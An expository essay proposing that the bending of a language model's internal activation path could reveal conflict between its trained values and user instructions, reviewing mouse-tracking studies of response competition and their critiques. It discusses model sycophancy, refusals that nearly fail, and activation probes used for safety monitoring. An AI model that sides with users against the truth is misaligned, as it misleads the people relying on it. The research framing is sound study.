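# Trajectory curvature as a signal of conflict between a language model's values and its instructions

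## The question and the terms it needs

Psychologists sometimes record the path of a computer mouse to find out whether a person wavered between two answers. *Movement tracking of psychological processes* (Wulff, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard task. A person reads the word "whale" and moves the cursor to one of two labels, "mammal" or "fish". The cursor ends on "mammal", the correct answer, but drifts toward "fish" on the way. Psychologists take the drift as a sign that the person was also drawn to the wrong answer.

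A language model can face a similar choice. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) give models multiple-choice questions, first plain and then with a line from the user such as "I believe the right answer is B". The user's answer is always wrong. Suppose a chat model picks C when the user offers no opinion. When the user suggests B, the model has a reason to give either answer and must choose between them.

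The hypothesis is that conflict bends a path toward the losing response in both people and language models. The person's path is the movement of the hand across a screen, and the model's is the sequence of internal states from the question to the answer. Conflict means that two incompatible responses both have support inside the system before it gives one. The competitor is the losing response or, more generally, the wrong but tempting one. Response competition is a more specific idea from psychology, that in people rival responses are active at once and influence behaviour until one wins.

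We look inside the model because its printed answer is a poor guide to how close it came to giving another. If the model prints C despite the user's hint towards B, B may have had no support at any stage, or it may have led until the last few steps. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model that echoes a user's correct claim can look identical from the outside to one that echoes a false claim, since both repeat what the user said. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), two models can match on every input and output while one relies on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts, so behavioural tests alone cannot tell them apart before something goes wrong.

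A model might refuse a harmful request in every test yet come close to complying each time. This case is interesting for safety work because a small change of wording might make the model comply, and a developer would want to know that before release. A narrow margin inside the network need not make the refusal fragile, though, so somebody would have to check. Developers already watch activations, the numbers inside a running network, for signs of trouble, mostly with small classifiers. Wu and Wei (2026) explain in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* that each new model or area of harm requires a fresh classifier and fresh labelled examples. A bend in the trajectory is appealing partly because developers could in principle measure it without labels. Both methods need access to the activations, which outsiders who can only send prompts usually lack.

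### From a prompt to an answer

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Each run is called a forward pass, so a single-letter reply takes one forward pass and a reply of two hundred tokens takes two hundred.

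The models at issue are transformers, the design behind most current chat systems. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe their structure in a way that makes talk of a "path" fairly natural. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then sends the vectors through a stack of layers; GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 96. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, in these models only earlier ones, and that is how the position where the answer will appear can come to reflect the user's "I believe". The second part, a small network called an MLP, works on each token's vector separately. (Elhage and colleagues count the two parts as separate layers and call the pair a block. Most of the papers on conflict count the pair as one layer.)

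Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. The residual stream is the running total for each token, made up of the original vector and everything the layers have added so far. Whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them adds something that cancels it. After the last layer, a final step called the unembedding turns the total into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula then converts the logits into probabilities.

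Each layer therefore adds one step between the token's first vector and the vector that determines the next token. A token's layer path is the sequence of its residual-stream vectors from the first layer to the last. A token path follows the vectors at one fixed layer from one token to the next. The layer path is the obvious choice for a one-letter answer, but the token path may be more useful for a long reply that starts out compliant and then turns into a refusal.

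The comparison with a hand is weaker than the shared word "path" suggests. A screen has two dimensions, and the experimenter has put "fish" in one corner, so anyone can see whether the cursor moves toward it. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and no one has assigned the answers positions in it. Its individual coordinates also have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole space and adjust the layers to match without changing the model's behavior. "Bends toward the competitor" is therefore meaningless until someone has found a direction in that space that represents the competitor.

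A second difficulty is that a person can take longer over a confusing case such as the whale, while a standard forward pass runs through the same number of layers for an easy question as for a hard one. In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) ask whether progress through the layers can stand in for the time course of a human decision. Their test items include the whale, with "mammal" as the correct answer and "fish" as the competitor.

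### How to read a vector halfway through

The logit lens is the simplest way to find out which answer is most probable partway through a model's computation. The researcher takes the residual-stream vector after, say, layer 12 of 32 and applies the unembedding to it, as if layer 12 were the last, which gives a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Repeating this at every layer shows how the ranking of tokens develops, including whether "fish" and "mammal" change places.

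The method assumes that vectors from the middle layers are in the format the final step expects, which may not be true. Barez and colleagues consider this its main weakness, because the lens can recover some information from a middle layer without accurately showing what that layer is doing. The tuned lens is meant to correct the mismatch by learning an adjustment for each layer that brings the reading as close as possible to the model's eventual output. This helps with the format, but a tool fitted to predict the final answer may smooth over the layers where another answer was ahead, which are the ones a researcher looking for conflict hopes to find. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that the learned corrections can obscure intermediate steps.

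Both lenses also predict only the next token. This works well when the choice is between "B" and "C", which differ from the first token, but much less well for refusals. "I can help with that" and "I can't help with that" both begin with "I", so a reading taken just before the first word may show no conflict between these opposite replies.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations to detect a property the researcher has labelled. The name goes back to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which used probes to measure how well each layer of a network separates the categories of its task. To build a probe for false statements, a researcher collects activations from many true and false sentences and fits a weighted sum of the coordinates that is high for one group and low for the other. The property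 need not correspond to any particular next token, so researchers can use a probe to look for properties that a lens can't show.

A probe will detect whatever separates the two labeled groups, which may not be the property the labels are meant to mark. In Wu and Wei's data on sycophancy, the habit of siding with a user over the truth, the user states a claim in every conversation and the assistant agrees. The label records whether the claim is false. A probe that sorts these conversations correctly might have detected something about deference, or it might equally have detected that one group contains false statements, which would be true even if no user were present.

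A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls this the difference between availability and causal use, and it applies to lenses as well. A vector can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. To show that information affects the output, a researcher has to change it and see whether the output changes, for instance by activation patching, which replaces activations in one run with those from another. A failed linear probe doesn't show that the information is absent. It tests only whether a weighted sum can recover the property, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses that information can be present in a form that no weighted sum will find.

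### Sycophancy, refusal and trained values

Sycophancy is putting agreement with the user, or pleasing them, ahead of accuracy or sound judgement. A narrower definition, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces to Sharma and colleagues, covers responses that match the user's beliefs rather than the truth. The wider definition is better here because a response can flatter the user or give bad advice without saying anything false. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions: the user signals a belief, a preference or a view of themselves; the response shifts toward that signal; and the shift damages something such as factual grounding, proper caveats or scrutiny of a premise. Warmth alone is not sycophancy, nor is agreeing with a user who is right or changing an answer in response to a good argument.

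Research on conflict also needs to be limited to questions where the model knows the answer. If a model doesn't know the answer and agrees with the user, the result may look sycophantic, but the user's answer didn't conflict with anything the model knew. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore analyse only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. Here, "knows" means only that the model reliably gives the correct answer when the prompt doesn't push it towards another one.

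A refusal is a response that does not deliver what the user asked for. Models sometimes announce a refusal and then supply the material, or agree and supply nothing. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, therefore classify a response by what it delivers and ignore what it announces, with a middle category for partial compliance. They also sort refusals by the reason given in the response: the model lacks the ability, its rules forbid the task, the act is wrong, or no reason at all. A refusal need not involve values, as when a model declines to open a file because it has no access to files. The stated reason is also part of the output, so a response can cite ethics regardless of what happened in the model's layers.

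"Trained values" is the loosest of these terms. Here it means dispositions that a model acquires in training, such as a tendency to give accurate answers or to withhold instructions for making a weapon. Much of that training uses human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Direct preference optimization has the same aim but takes fewer steps. The term doesn't imply that a model cares about honesty or feels anything when it faces a conflict. Calling a model "torn" is shorthand for saying that two responses have support at once.

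The same training can also work against these values. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that found biases in the preference data that teach models to agree with users. Models also learn to follow instructions through training, so a conflict between values and instructions can be a conflict between two trained dispositions. When a user asks for flattery, for example, the tendencies to be honest and to comply may both come from training. Honesty counts as the "value" because developers meant it to prevail in such cases.

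### What a bend would have to show

Three claims are easy to confuse but need separate evidence: that the path bends, that the bend reflects competition between responses, and that the competition is between trained values and an instruction.

A bend in the path is weak evidence of conflict on its own. Layers do different jobs, so there is no reason to expect a straight path even for a question with one obvious answer. A path would be informative if it bent more, or at a different point, than the path for a closely matched prompt without the conflict. Matching the prompts is hard because adding "I believe the right answer is B" also makes the prompt longer and puts an extra "B" in it.

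Reading a bend as a sign of competition requires an additional assumption about what causes bends. Research on hand movements assumes that the evaluation of rival responses keeps "leaking" into the movement, as *Lost to translation* puts it. Wulff and colleagues think the link between preference and movement has good support, but they regard exactly how one shapes the other as an open question. *Using mouse cursor tracking to investigate online cognition* points out that inferring a mental process from a deflected cursor is a reverse inference. Competition may well produce bends, but if other things do too, a bend does not show that competition took place. In a model, those other things could include an unusual word, a long prompt or plain uncertainty spread over many answers. A straight path does not rule out competition either, because two responses could compete while the vector keeps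 to one direction and covers the distance more slowly.

Competition between possible answers need not involve values or instructions. In the whale example, "fish" competes with the correct answer only because whales look like fish. Hu and colleagues also run their items on base models, which have learned to predict text but have not had the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Signs of competition in such a model would not be signs of a conflict involving the values that assistant training instils.

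The multiple-choice example is also ambiguous. A user who writes "I believe the right answer is B" has not told the model to say B. The model might become more likely to choose B because it has learned to please users, because models often repeat what they have just read, or because a user's opinion is sometimes decent evidence. Only the first explanation comes close to a conflict over values, and even then the user has not instructed the model to set accuracy aside. An explicit request for a false answer would be such an instruction, but the researcher would still need separate evidence that the model has a trained disposition against giving one.

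## How mouse-tracking measures competing responses

Mouse-tracking requires little beyond an ordinary computer. The researcher compares cursor paths from trials expected to involve competing responses with paths from trials expected to involve none, because people's paths tend to curve a little even when they have no doubt about where to click.

### From one trial to an average path

*A State Space Approach to Dynamic Modeling of Mouse-Tracking Data* (Calcagnì, Lombardi and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual layout of a mouse-tracking task. The participant clicks a start button at the bottom centre of the screen. A stimulus then appears, such as the word "hen", with one option in each upper corner, such as "mammal" and "bird". The participant moves the cursor to an option and clicks it, while the software records the cursor's horizontal and vertical positions. *Open-source software for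 mouse-tracking in Qualtrics to measure category competition* (Mathur and Reichling, 2019) presents a program that records the position every 16 to 18 milliseconds, or about 60 times a second.

The method works only if people move while they are still deciding. Someone who decides before moving the mouse leaves a path that shows only their final choice. Mathur and Reichling's program therefore warns participants after any trial in which they left the cursor still for more than 700 milliseconds or took more than five seconds to answer. Other researchers set no limit on answering time. *Lost to translation* examines how design choices like these can change the paths.

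Before averaging the raw paths, the researcher shifts each one to start at (0,0). The researcher then mirrors the paths that ended on the right, by flipping the sign of the horizontal coordinate, so that every chosen option sits at the upper left. Without mirroring, bends to the left and to the right would cancel out.

Trials differ in duration, so researchers resample each path at 101 equally spaced moments, from 0 to 100 percent of the movement. If a movement lasted 1,200 milliseconds, the halfway point falls at 600. If the software has no reading for that exact moment, linear interpolation estimates the position from the readings on either side. For example, horizontal positions of −0.20 at 590 milliseconds and −0.26 at 610 give −0.23 at 600. Researchers then average the positions at each step across all trials of one kind and test whether two kinds of trial differ at that step. With 101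 tests, some differences will turn up by chance, so researchers look for an unbroken run of them.

Resampling every path to 101 points removes information about how long each answer took. An answer that took 800 milliseconds and one that took 2,400 end up with the same number of points, so the average path doesn't show that one took three times as long. Researchers have to analyze durations separately.

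### Scoring the shape and the timing

Maximum deviation is the largest distance between the cursor's path and the straight line from the start to the chosen option. Curve area is the area between the path and that line, and it usually has a sign. In *Unfolding Visual Lexical Decision in Time*, where people sorted letter strings into words and non-words, a positive area means the cursor travelled on the side of the rejected answer. Horizontal direction changes, often called x-flips, are the number of times the cursor switches between moving left and right.

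To see how the scores behave, put the start at (0,0), the chosen option at (−1,1) and the competitor at (1,1). Suppose the cursor goes straight up to (0,1) and then left to the target. The corner at (0,1) is the point farthest from the direct line, at a distance of 1/√2, or about 0.71. The path and the line enclose a right triangle with two sides of length 1, so the curve area is 0.5. Here is that path beside three others:

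| Path | Maximum deviation | Curve area | Direction changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0), (−1,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,0), (0,1), (−1,1) | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0,0), (0.5,0.5), (−1,1) | 0.71 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0,0), (−0.5,0), (−0.5,1), (−1,1) | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |

The path through (0.5,0.5) heads directly for the competitor and then turns back, whereas the path through (0,1) never moves sideways toward the competitor. Both have the same deviation and area, so only the number of direction changes distinguishes them. The path in the bottom row bends equally to both sides of the line, so its positive and negative areas cancel. Laboratories also define these measures differently. Mathur and Reichling measure deviation horizontally, which would change both values of 0.71 to 1.

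Time of peak acceleration is when the cursor's speed rises fastest. Researchers can read a late peak as a late commitment to one option. Suppose the cursor takes 600 milliseconds to go up to (0,1) and 200 to go the same distance left. Its speed triples at the corner, so the peak comes at 600 milliseconds, three quarters of the way through. If each leg takes 400 milliseconds, the cursor's speed stays the same at the corner, and it accelerates only at the start. Both paths have the same shape, so they have the same deviation and area, but their times of peak acceleration differ.

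### The theory of continuous competition

Researchers usually treat a bend as a sign of competition because of an argument by the psychologist Michael Spivey and his colleagues. They proposed that each stage of mental processing continuously passes partial results to the next. A listener who has so far heard "can" has both "candle" and "candy" partly active. Both pictures attract the hand, so it heads between them and turns toward one only as the rest of the word weakens the other. On the view they opposed, each stage finishes before it passes on a result, so the motor system gets a destination only after the listener has settled on a word.

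*Continuous attraction toward phonological competitors* (Spivey, Grosjean and Knoblich, 2005) tested this on 42 Cornell undergraduates. Two pictures appeared in the upper corners of the screen, and half a second later a recorded voice named one of them. On some trials the two names began alike (candle and candy), and on control trials they did not (candle and jacket). The researchers used the delay because in pilot studies, when the pictures and voice started together, people sometimes waited for the whole word before moving. With the delay, they were usually already moving straight upward when the voice began.

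People clicked the wrong picture on 8.9 percent of trials with similar names and 2.5 percent of control trials. Spivey and colleagues analysed only the trials with correct answers. On those trials, the movement took 1,477 milliseconds and covered 30.4 centimetres when the names were similar, compared with 1,360 milliseconds and 26.7 centimetres in the control trials. The cursor was reliably closer to the correct picture than to the wrong one from step 43 of the 101 in the control trials, but only from step 76 when the names were similar. The average path with similar names resembled the second one in the table, with the hand moving up between the pictures for longer before it turned.

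One detail fits the theory less well. When the names were similar, the cursor was already closer to the wrong picture at step 4 than in the control trials, even though the voice on an average trial didn't begin until about a tenth of the way into the movement. Spivey and colleagues attribute this to trials in which people started moving late and had already heard part of the word. That may be right, but the pictures had been visible for half a second, so people could also have noticed that the names were alike before hearing the word.

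An average can also mislead. If people go straight to the candle on half the trials, and on the other half set off for the candy and then swerve, the average will be a gentle curve that no hand ever traced. The stage view could explain that pattern easily: the listener picked the wrong word and then replaced it. Spivey and colleagues therefore looked at the curve areas of single trials. Two kinds of trial ought to produce two humps in the distribution. They used a bimodality coefficient, which for large samples is roughly

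b = (skewness² + 1) / kurtosis.

Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution, measures how much of it is in a sharp peak and long tails. Values of b above 0.555 suggest more than one hump. The 611 trials with similar names had a skewness of 0.658 and a kurtosis of 3.76, so b was (0.658² + 1)/3.76, or 0.38. For the control trials, b was 0.37. When the researchers put the two distributions on the same scale and ran a further test, they found no difference in shape.

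This is decent evidence against a simple mixture of straight paths and sharp corrections. Each person supplied only about 15 usable trials of each kind, however, so the researchers had to pool everyone's trials, and pooling can blur a pattern that exists within individuals. Other psychologists disputed the broader inference from curves to competition in 2009, and Spivey, Dale and colleagues replied in *Do Curved Reaching Movements Emerge From Competing Perceptions?*

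Spivey and colleagues also built a simulation, which makes the theory more precise than the word "leak" does. An existing model of speech recognition, TRACE, supplies the activation of each word as the sound comes in. A second network holds one set of activations for the words and another for the visible pictures. On every cycle, the program rescales each set to sum to 1 and averages each word's activation with that of its picture. It then multiplies each activation by the matching average and adds the result to that activation. Suppose both pictures are at 0.5, and the sound so far gives the word "candle" an activation of 0.6 and "candy" 0.4. The averages are 0.55 and 0.45. The candle picture rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.775 and the candy picture to 0.725, which rescale to 0.517 and 0.483. The candle's lead is slight after one cycle but grows over many. A picture that isn't on the screen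 starts at zero and stays there, because each increase is proportional to the picture's current activation.

At each time step, the program then decides at random whether each picture pulls the cursor, and a more active picture pulls it more often. One picture moves the cursor up and to the left, the other up and to the right. If both pull at once, the sideways movements cancel, so the cursor climbs between the pictures while they are about equally active. The simulated distances to the two pictures followed the human ones fairly well (r² = 0.76), although the simulated cursor turned toward one picture somewhat earlier than people did. Part of the resemblance was built in, because Spivey and colleagues programmed the cursor to slow in mid-movement and near the goal, as human hands do.

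### Atypical animals

Similar names compete for only a fraction of a second, until the speaker gets to the part where they differ. In 2007 Spivey and two Cornell colleagues studied competition that the stimulus itself doesn't resolve. They asked students to sort animals into categories and compared six atypical animals, such as the whale, the penguin and the bat, with 13 typical ones, such as the cat and the salmon. Calcagnì and colleagues use this task as their model example of the method, and Hu and colleagues' tests of language models include a similar item about a whale.

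The researchers varied the wrong answer, which is the most useful part of the design. One version paired the whale with "mammal" and "fish", and another with "mammal" and "bird", which a whale resembles much less. If the mouse path curves only because a whale is hard to classify, it should curve equally in both versions. If it curves because people are drawn to "fish", it should be straighter when "bird" is the wrong answer. The researchers ran both versions with written names and again with pictures. They counted a difference between atypical and typical animals only if it held for at least eight steps in a row, a threshold they had set by simulating 10,000 experiments.

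| Animal shown as | Wrong option for the whale | Participants | Consecutive steps with a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | fish | 41 | 38 |
| Word | bird | 41 | 8 |
| Picture | fish | 45 | 61 |
| Picture | bird | 39 | 66 |

With words, the result was close to what competition predicts. Replacing the tempting wrong answer with a poor one shortened the run from 38 steps to the minimum of eight. With pictures, the replacement did not shorten the run. When "fish" was an option, the cursor still travelled farther (1,017 pixels against 806) and people took longer to answer, but the average paths for atypical animals in the two versions did not differ for more than eight steps in a row.

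The researchers explained this by saying that a picture of a whale matches "mammal" so poorly that even "bird" becomes a serious competitor. That could be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a bend now counts as competition whether the wrong answer is attractive or the right one is unattractive. General uncertainty about the whale would produce much the same result. With only six atypical animals, some of the effect may also be due to which animals were chosen. The experiments with words are therefore better evidence. Any study of a language model could copy their control, which was to vary the competitor while keeping the question fixed.

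### Moral choices

None of this involves values, but *Action Dynamics Reveal Parallel Competition in Decision Making* (McKinstry, Dale and Spivey, 2008) comes closer. It asked people to judge statements such as "murder is sometimes justified", with which a person may both agree and disagree, and reported that their reaching movements were pulled toward both responses.

*Conflict in moral and nonmoral decision making* (Gautheron, Quinton and Smeding, 2024) took a more direct approach. In it, 42 students said whether they would perform short everyday actions, some moral ("vandalize a park") and some not ("write an email"). Each action came with a gain or a loss of €1 or €100. A choice involved conflict when the money went against the student's inclination, such as a €100 loss for something they would otherwise do. Students answered on a slider from "Not at all" to "Absolutely" rather than choosing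 between two corners, so the researchers tracked the cursor's sideways position over time instead of using curve area.

On a scale where 1 stood for the extreme of the person's usual inclination and −1 for the opposite extreme, the average answer was 0.68 without conflict and 0.23 with it. Conflict also lengthened the average response from 2.34 to 2.55 seconds. When €100 favored the opposite answer, people stayed closer to their usual inclination for moral actions, with an average of 0.38, than for nonmoral actions, where the average fell past the midpoint to −0.26.

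In those high-stakes nonmoral decisions, the cursor first drifted toward the usual answer, then turned toward the other side about halfway through the movement. We would expect such a reversal if people were torn, but it was tiny, 0.039 at its peak on a scale from −1 to 1. Gautheron and colleagues suggest that people may have considered the money later than the action, or that they had a general bias toward "Absolutely". The cursor also left the centre earlier in moral decisions than in nonmoral ones, after 35 percent of the movement rather than 55 percent, although moral decisions took no less time overall.

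The mouse paths need to be interpreted with some caution. The slider shrank whenever the mouse stopped, and a trial failed if the slider vanished, so students who wanted more time could wiggle the mouse to keep the slider from vanishing. This would have made a count of direction changes nearly useless. Gautheron and colleagues excluded the 35 percent of trials with more than ten back-and-forth movements from the path analysis. They also inferred each student's inclination from the same answers they later analysed, so the label "conflict" isn't fully independent of the result.

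### False answers on instruction

*The action dynamics of overcoming the truth* (Duran, Dale and McNamara, 2010) reports the human experiment that most resembles asking a model for a falsehood. Twenty-six students answered questions about their own lives, such as whether they had ever eaten pizza, by pointing a Wii Remote, a handheld game controller, at a large screen. Each question appeared one word at a time. The "yes" and "no" boxes appeared with the last word, along with a circle that was green if the student should answer truthfully and red if the student should answer falsely. Because the circle appeared only then, nobody could prepare a lie in advance.

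Afterwards the students answered all the questions again, truthfully this time, and the researchers discarded trials where the two sets of answers were incompatible. Vennemeyer and colleagues' neutral prompts serve a similar purpose for language models.

When people gave false answers, their paths curved toward the truth. Their paths showed no comparable curve toward the lie when they answered truthfully. The path of a false "yes" differed from that of a true "yes" for 58 consecutive steps, and the path of a false "no" differed from that of a true "no" for 29. A false "yes" took 2.81 seconds on average, compared with 2.00 for a true one. The hand reached its top speed later when the answer was false, and it changed horizontal direction more often, 3.9 times for a false "yes" compared with 2.2 for a true one.

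That asymmetry suggests that the true answer becomes active even when people are told to give the false one. The experiment therefore shows competition between a known fact and an instruction, but it doesn't establish whether honesty played a part. The students had been told to lie, deceived nobody and had no reason to feel bad. When the circle was red, they had to work out the true answer and then choose its opposite. Someone with no scruples about lying would need the same two steps to follow a rule such as "click the wrong box when the circle is red."

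### Temptation and later behaviour

Studies of self-control, unlike the other experiments, link the path to what people did afterwards. *Resisting Temptation* (Stillman, Medvedev and Ferguson, 2017) reports four studies of choices between a long-term goal and a short-term temptation. In one, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Your Hands May Reveal the Struggle to Maintain Self-Control*, 81 students made 100 choices between a healthy food and an unhealthy one, such as Brussels sprouts and a brownie. The researchers told them to pick whichever would better serve their health and fitness goals, so each trial had a correct answer. At the end, the students could freely take an apple or a candy bar.

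The students who took the candy bar had tended to move the cursor closer to the unhealthy foods, including on trials where they clicked the healthy one. In two further studies, students chose between $25 today and $45 in 180 days, and those with lower self-control also moved the cursor along different paths. This is the nearest human parallel to the hope that a model's internal path could reveal a refusal that nearly failed, because the recorded answers look alike but the path to them carries information about later behavior.

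A simpler explanation is that people who love candy drift toward pictures of it and later eat it, without any conflict. *Resisting Temptation* partly addresses this. People who were successful at self-control showed less conflict only in choices that involved self-control, so they weren't just better with a mouse. The result also held both when the researchers measured self-control and when they manipulated it. But a difference between groups doesn't mean that a single curved path can predict one person's next choice.

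The same experiments also provide evidence on whether temptation and goal compete at the same time or one after the other. If an impulse came first and willpower later, the cursor should head for the brownie and then turn sharply. In an article for The Conversation about the studies, which involved more than 650 volunteers, the researchers write that only a minority of successful trials showed this pattern and that smooth curves were much more common. But smooth curves can also occur when one consideration starts to influence the choice before the other. *Dietary Self-Control Is Related to the Speed With Which Attributes of Healthfulness* used mouse paths to estimate when each consideration begins to influence a choice, and found that taste began about 195 milliseconds before health. During that interval, the hand may be responding to taste alone because the conflict with health has not yet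 begun.

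## What a curved hand path does and does not show

Most of the results so far are averages, which can hide a mixture of different kinds of path. Critics have also pointed out that a late decision could curve a path without any pull toward the rejected answer, that hand movements curve for reasons unrelated to the decision, and that the amount of curvature changes with the rules of the experiment. Similar objections apply to inferring conflict from the path of a model's activations.

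### Averages of unlike paths

Suppose people choose "mammal" on 100 trials, and a path that goes all the way to "fish" and back scores a deviation of 1.0. If the cursor goes straight to "mammal" on 70 trials and to "fish" first on 30, the mean deviation is 0.30. The mean would be the same if all 100 paths bent by 0.30. That would suggest a slight pull toward "fish" on every trial, whereas the mixture suggests a wrong first choice on 30 trials and no visible pull on the rest.

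Spivey and colleagues used the bimodality coefficient, b, to look for such mixtures, and treated values above 0.555 as a sign of more than one hump. That cut-off is the value for a flat distribution, in which every score within a range is equally common. A flat distribution has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 1.8, so b is 1/1.8, or about 0.556. A normal distribution has a b of 0.33. The mixture of 70 straight paths and 30 full reversals has a b of 1, the highest value possible.

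In real data, b can mislead in both directions. An exponential distribution has a single peak at zero and a long tail. Its skewness is 2 and its kurtosis is 9, so b is 5/9, exactly the cut-off, and a slightly more skewed distribution would exceed it despite having only one peak. Mouse data can easily look like this, since many paths are almost straight. In the other direction, suppose there are three distinct kinds of path, with a quarter of trials scoring 0, half scoring 0.5 and a quarter scoring 1. Here b is only 0.5, below the cut-off, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that the paths were all of one kind.

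The second error matters in practice because Wulff and colleagues report that when paths fall into types, there are typically more than two. Spivey's value of 0.38 therefore does not rule out a mixture of three or four types. Hartigan's dip test, a common alternative to b, starts from the assumption of a single hump, and Fischer and Hartmann (2014), in *Pushing forward in embodied cognition*, warn against treating a result just short of significance as evidence that this assumption is true.

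Wulff and colleagues avoid the problem by classifying each path separately. They use a German version of the animal experiment, in which 60 people gave 1,064 correct answers. The software resamples each path to 20 points spaced evenly along its length, so that the cursor's speed makes no difference. It then measures how far those points lie from each of five standard shapes and assigns the path to the nearest one. The shapes came from an earlier analysis of many published datasets. In an abrupt change of mind, for example, the cursor moves straight to the rejected answer and then straight across to the chosen one. In a double change of mind, it heads for the chosen answer, crosses to the other and comes back.

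| Type of path | Typical animals | Atypical animals |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 68% | 52% |
| Gently curved | 16% | 12% |
| Smooth change of mind | 7% | 12% |
| Abrupt change of mind | 7% | 18% |
| Double change of mind | 2% | 8% |

Continuous competition should produce gently curved paths, but these were slightly less common for atypical animals than for typical ones. The average path for an atypical animal, such as a whale or a penguin, bends further mainly because more of the individual paths are changes of mind, which go to the wrong answer and back.

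These percentages depend on the chosen shapes, because the software assigns every path to one of them, even when none fits well. Wulff and colleagues found 34 paths that lay unusually far from every shape. When they had an algorithm form five groups without the standard shapes, it split the straight paths into two groups, each with about a third of the data. Their significance test for the table also treats the trials as independent, although each person supplied up to 19. Still, plots of the raw paths show the same two dominant patterns, straight movements and movements to the wrong answer, so the mixture isn't a product of the classification.

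A mixture of this kind is evidence against a steady, graded pull on every trial, but not against conflict. Moving the cursor all the way to "fish" before choosing "mammal" is better evidence of support for "fish" than a faint curve would be. It leaves open whether both answers had support at the same moment or one replaced the other.

### Attraction or a late decision

Some single paths do curve gently, and psychologists disagree about what those curves mean. Fischer and Hartmann accept a path as evidence that the competitor attracted the hand only if it enters the competitor's half of the screen. If the path bends but stays on the chosen side, they argue, the person may have decided later because the question was harder. The cursor would keep moving upward until the person knew the answer, and then turn. The path in the previous section that goes straight up and then left would fit this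 explanation.

Faulkenberry and Rey (2014), in *Extending the reach of mousetracking in numerical cognition*, reply that graded bends are enough. They cite an experiment by Santens and colleagues in which people judged whether a number was larger or smaller than 5. Paths curved more for numbers closer to 5, without entering the competitor's side. They also cite work on monkeys trained to report the direction of moving dots with an eye movement, in which the eyes' deviation varied with the difficulty of the judgement. They write that greater difficulty and greater competition are essentially synonymous in Spivey's framework.

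That reply is weaker than it looks. Both experiments show that bends vary with difficulty, but a late decision would produce the same pattern. And if difficulty and competition are the same by definition, no finding about difficulty can distinguish competition from indecision. Faulkenberry and Rey partly concede this by calling for more work on when researchers can and should separate the two.

Fischer and Hartmann's criterion for attraction, that the path must enter the competitor's half, is too strict. If the correct picture in Spivey's simulation pulls the cursor on 60 percent of time steps and the wrong one on 40 percent, the cursor drifts slowly toward the correct side. The wrong picture affects the movement throughout, yet the path will usually stay out of its half. An average path that does enter that half is not conclusive either, because, as Fischer and Hartmann point out, a few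 full reversals could pull the average there.

In *Unfolding Visual Lexical Decision in Time*, people took about 158 milliseconds longer to classify invented words than common ones, and their hand paths bent further toward the wrong answer. They began moving at about the same time for both, so a late start doesn't explain the extra bend. It could still come from people deciding later, while the hand was already moving.

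Wulff and colleagues also checked whether resampling every path to 101 steps could have distorted the result. The median response took 1,520 milliseconds for typical animals and 2,033 for atypical ones, so the same step corresponds to different times in the two conditions. They therefore compared trials of similar length in three groups: up to 1.5 seconds, 1.5 to 2.5 seconds, and 2.5 to 5 seconds. In every group, paths turned toward the chosen answer earlier for typical animals than for atypical ones. The delay for atypical animals is therefore real, but the comparison cannot show whether the competitor caused it.

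Changing the wrong option from "fish" to "bird" is one of the best controls in the field, but it does not fully establish whether the hand's path curves because the wrong option attracts it or because the decision comes late. A less tempting option also makes the question easier, so people decide earlier. The two explanations are easier to distinguish when the screen has many items in different places, because a late decision would not draw the hand toward one particular wrong item.

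Lins and Schöner used such a screen in *Computer mouse tracking reveals motor signatures in a cognitive task* (2019). Participants read a phrase such as "The blue item to the left of the red one", saw 12 coloured items and moved the cursor to the one described. Paths bent toward other blue items that fitted the description less well, which is good evidence of attraction.

But paths also bent toward items in the reference item's colour, red in this example, though people needed the red item only to work out which blue one the phrase meant. A red and blue pair in the reverse arrangement attracted the hand more than the sum of its two items' separate effects. Lins and Schöner conclude that the attraction depended on whether an item was relevant to the task, rather than whether it was a possible target. A hand's path can evidently bend toward something a person is only thinking about. The same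 problem could arise with a model if its activations shift toward an answer only because the prompt mentions it.

### How hands move

*Continuous Dynamics in Real-Time Cognition* describes mental activity as a continuous trajectory through a space of mental states, and offers mouse paths as part of the evidence. A mouse path can trace that trajectory only if the hand follows the decision from moment to moment. Research on reaching gives some reason to doubt that it does. According to Wulff and colleagues, the predominant view in that field is that a reach usually begins with a fast, preplanned movement, followed by a smaller, slower correction. Friedman, Brown and Finkbeiner proposed in 2013 that decisions, too, influence the hand only intermittently.

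A sudden decision can still produce a smooth curve if two straight movements overlap. Suppose a person starts moving the cursor upward, suddenly decides to go left, and begins the leftward movement before the upward one has finished. While the upward speed falls from 1 to 0, the leftward speed rises from 0 to 1. The cursor's direction therefore changes gradually from vertical to horizontal, passing 45 degrees halfway through the overlap. The psychologists who disputed Spivey's inference in 2009 made a similar argument.

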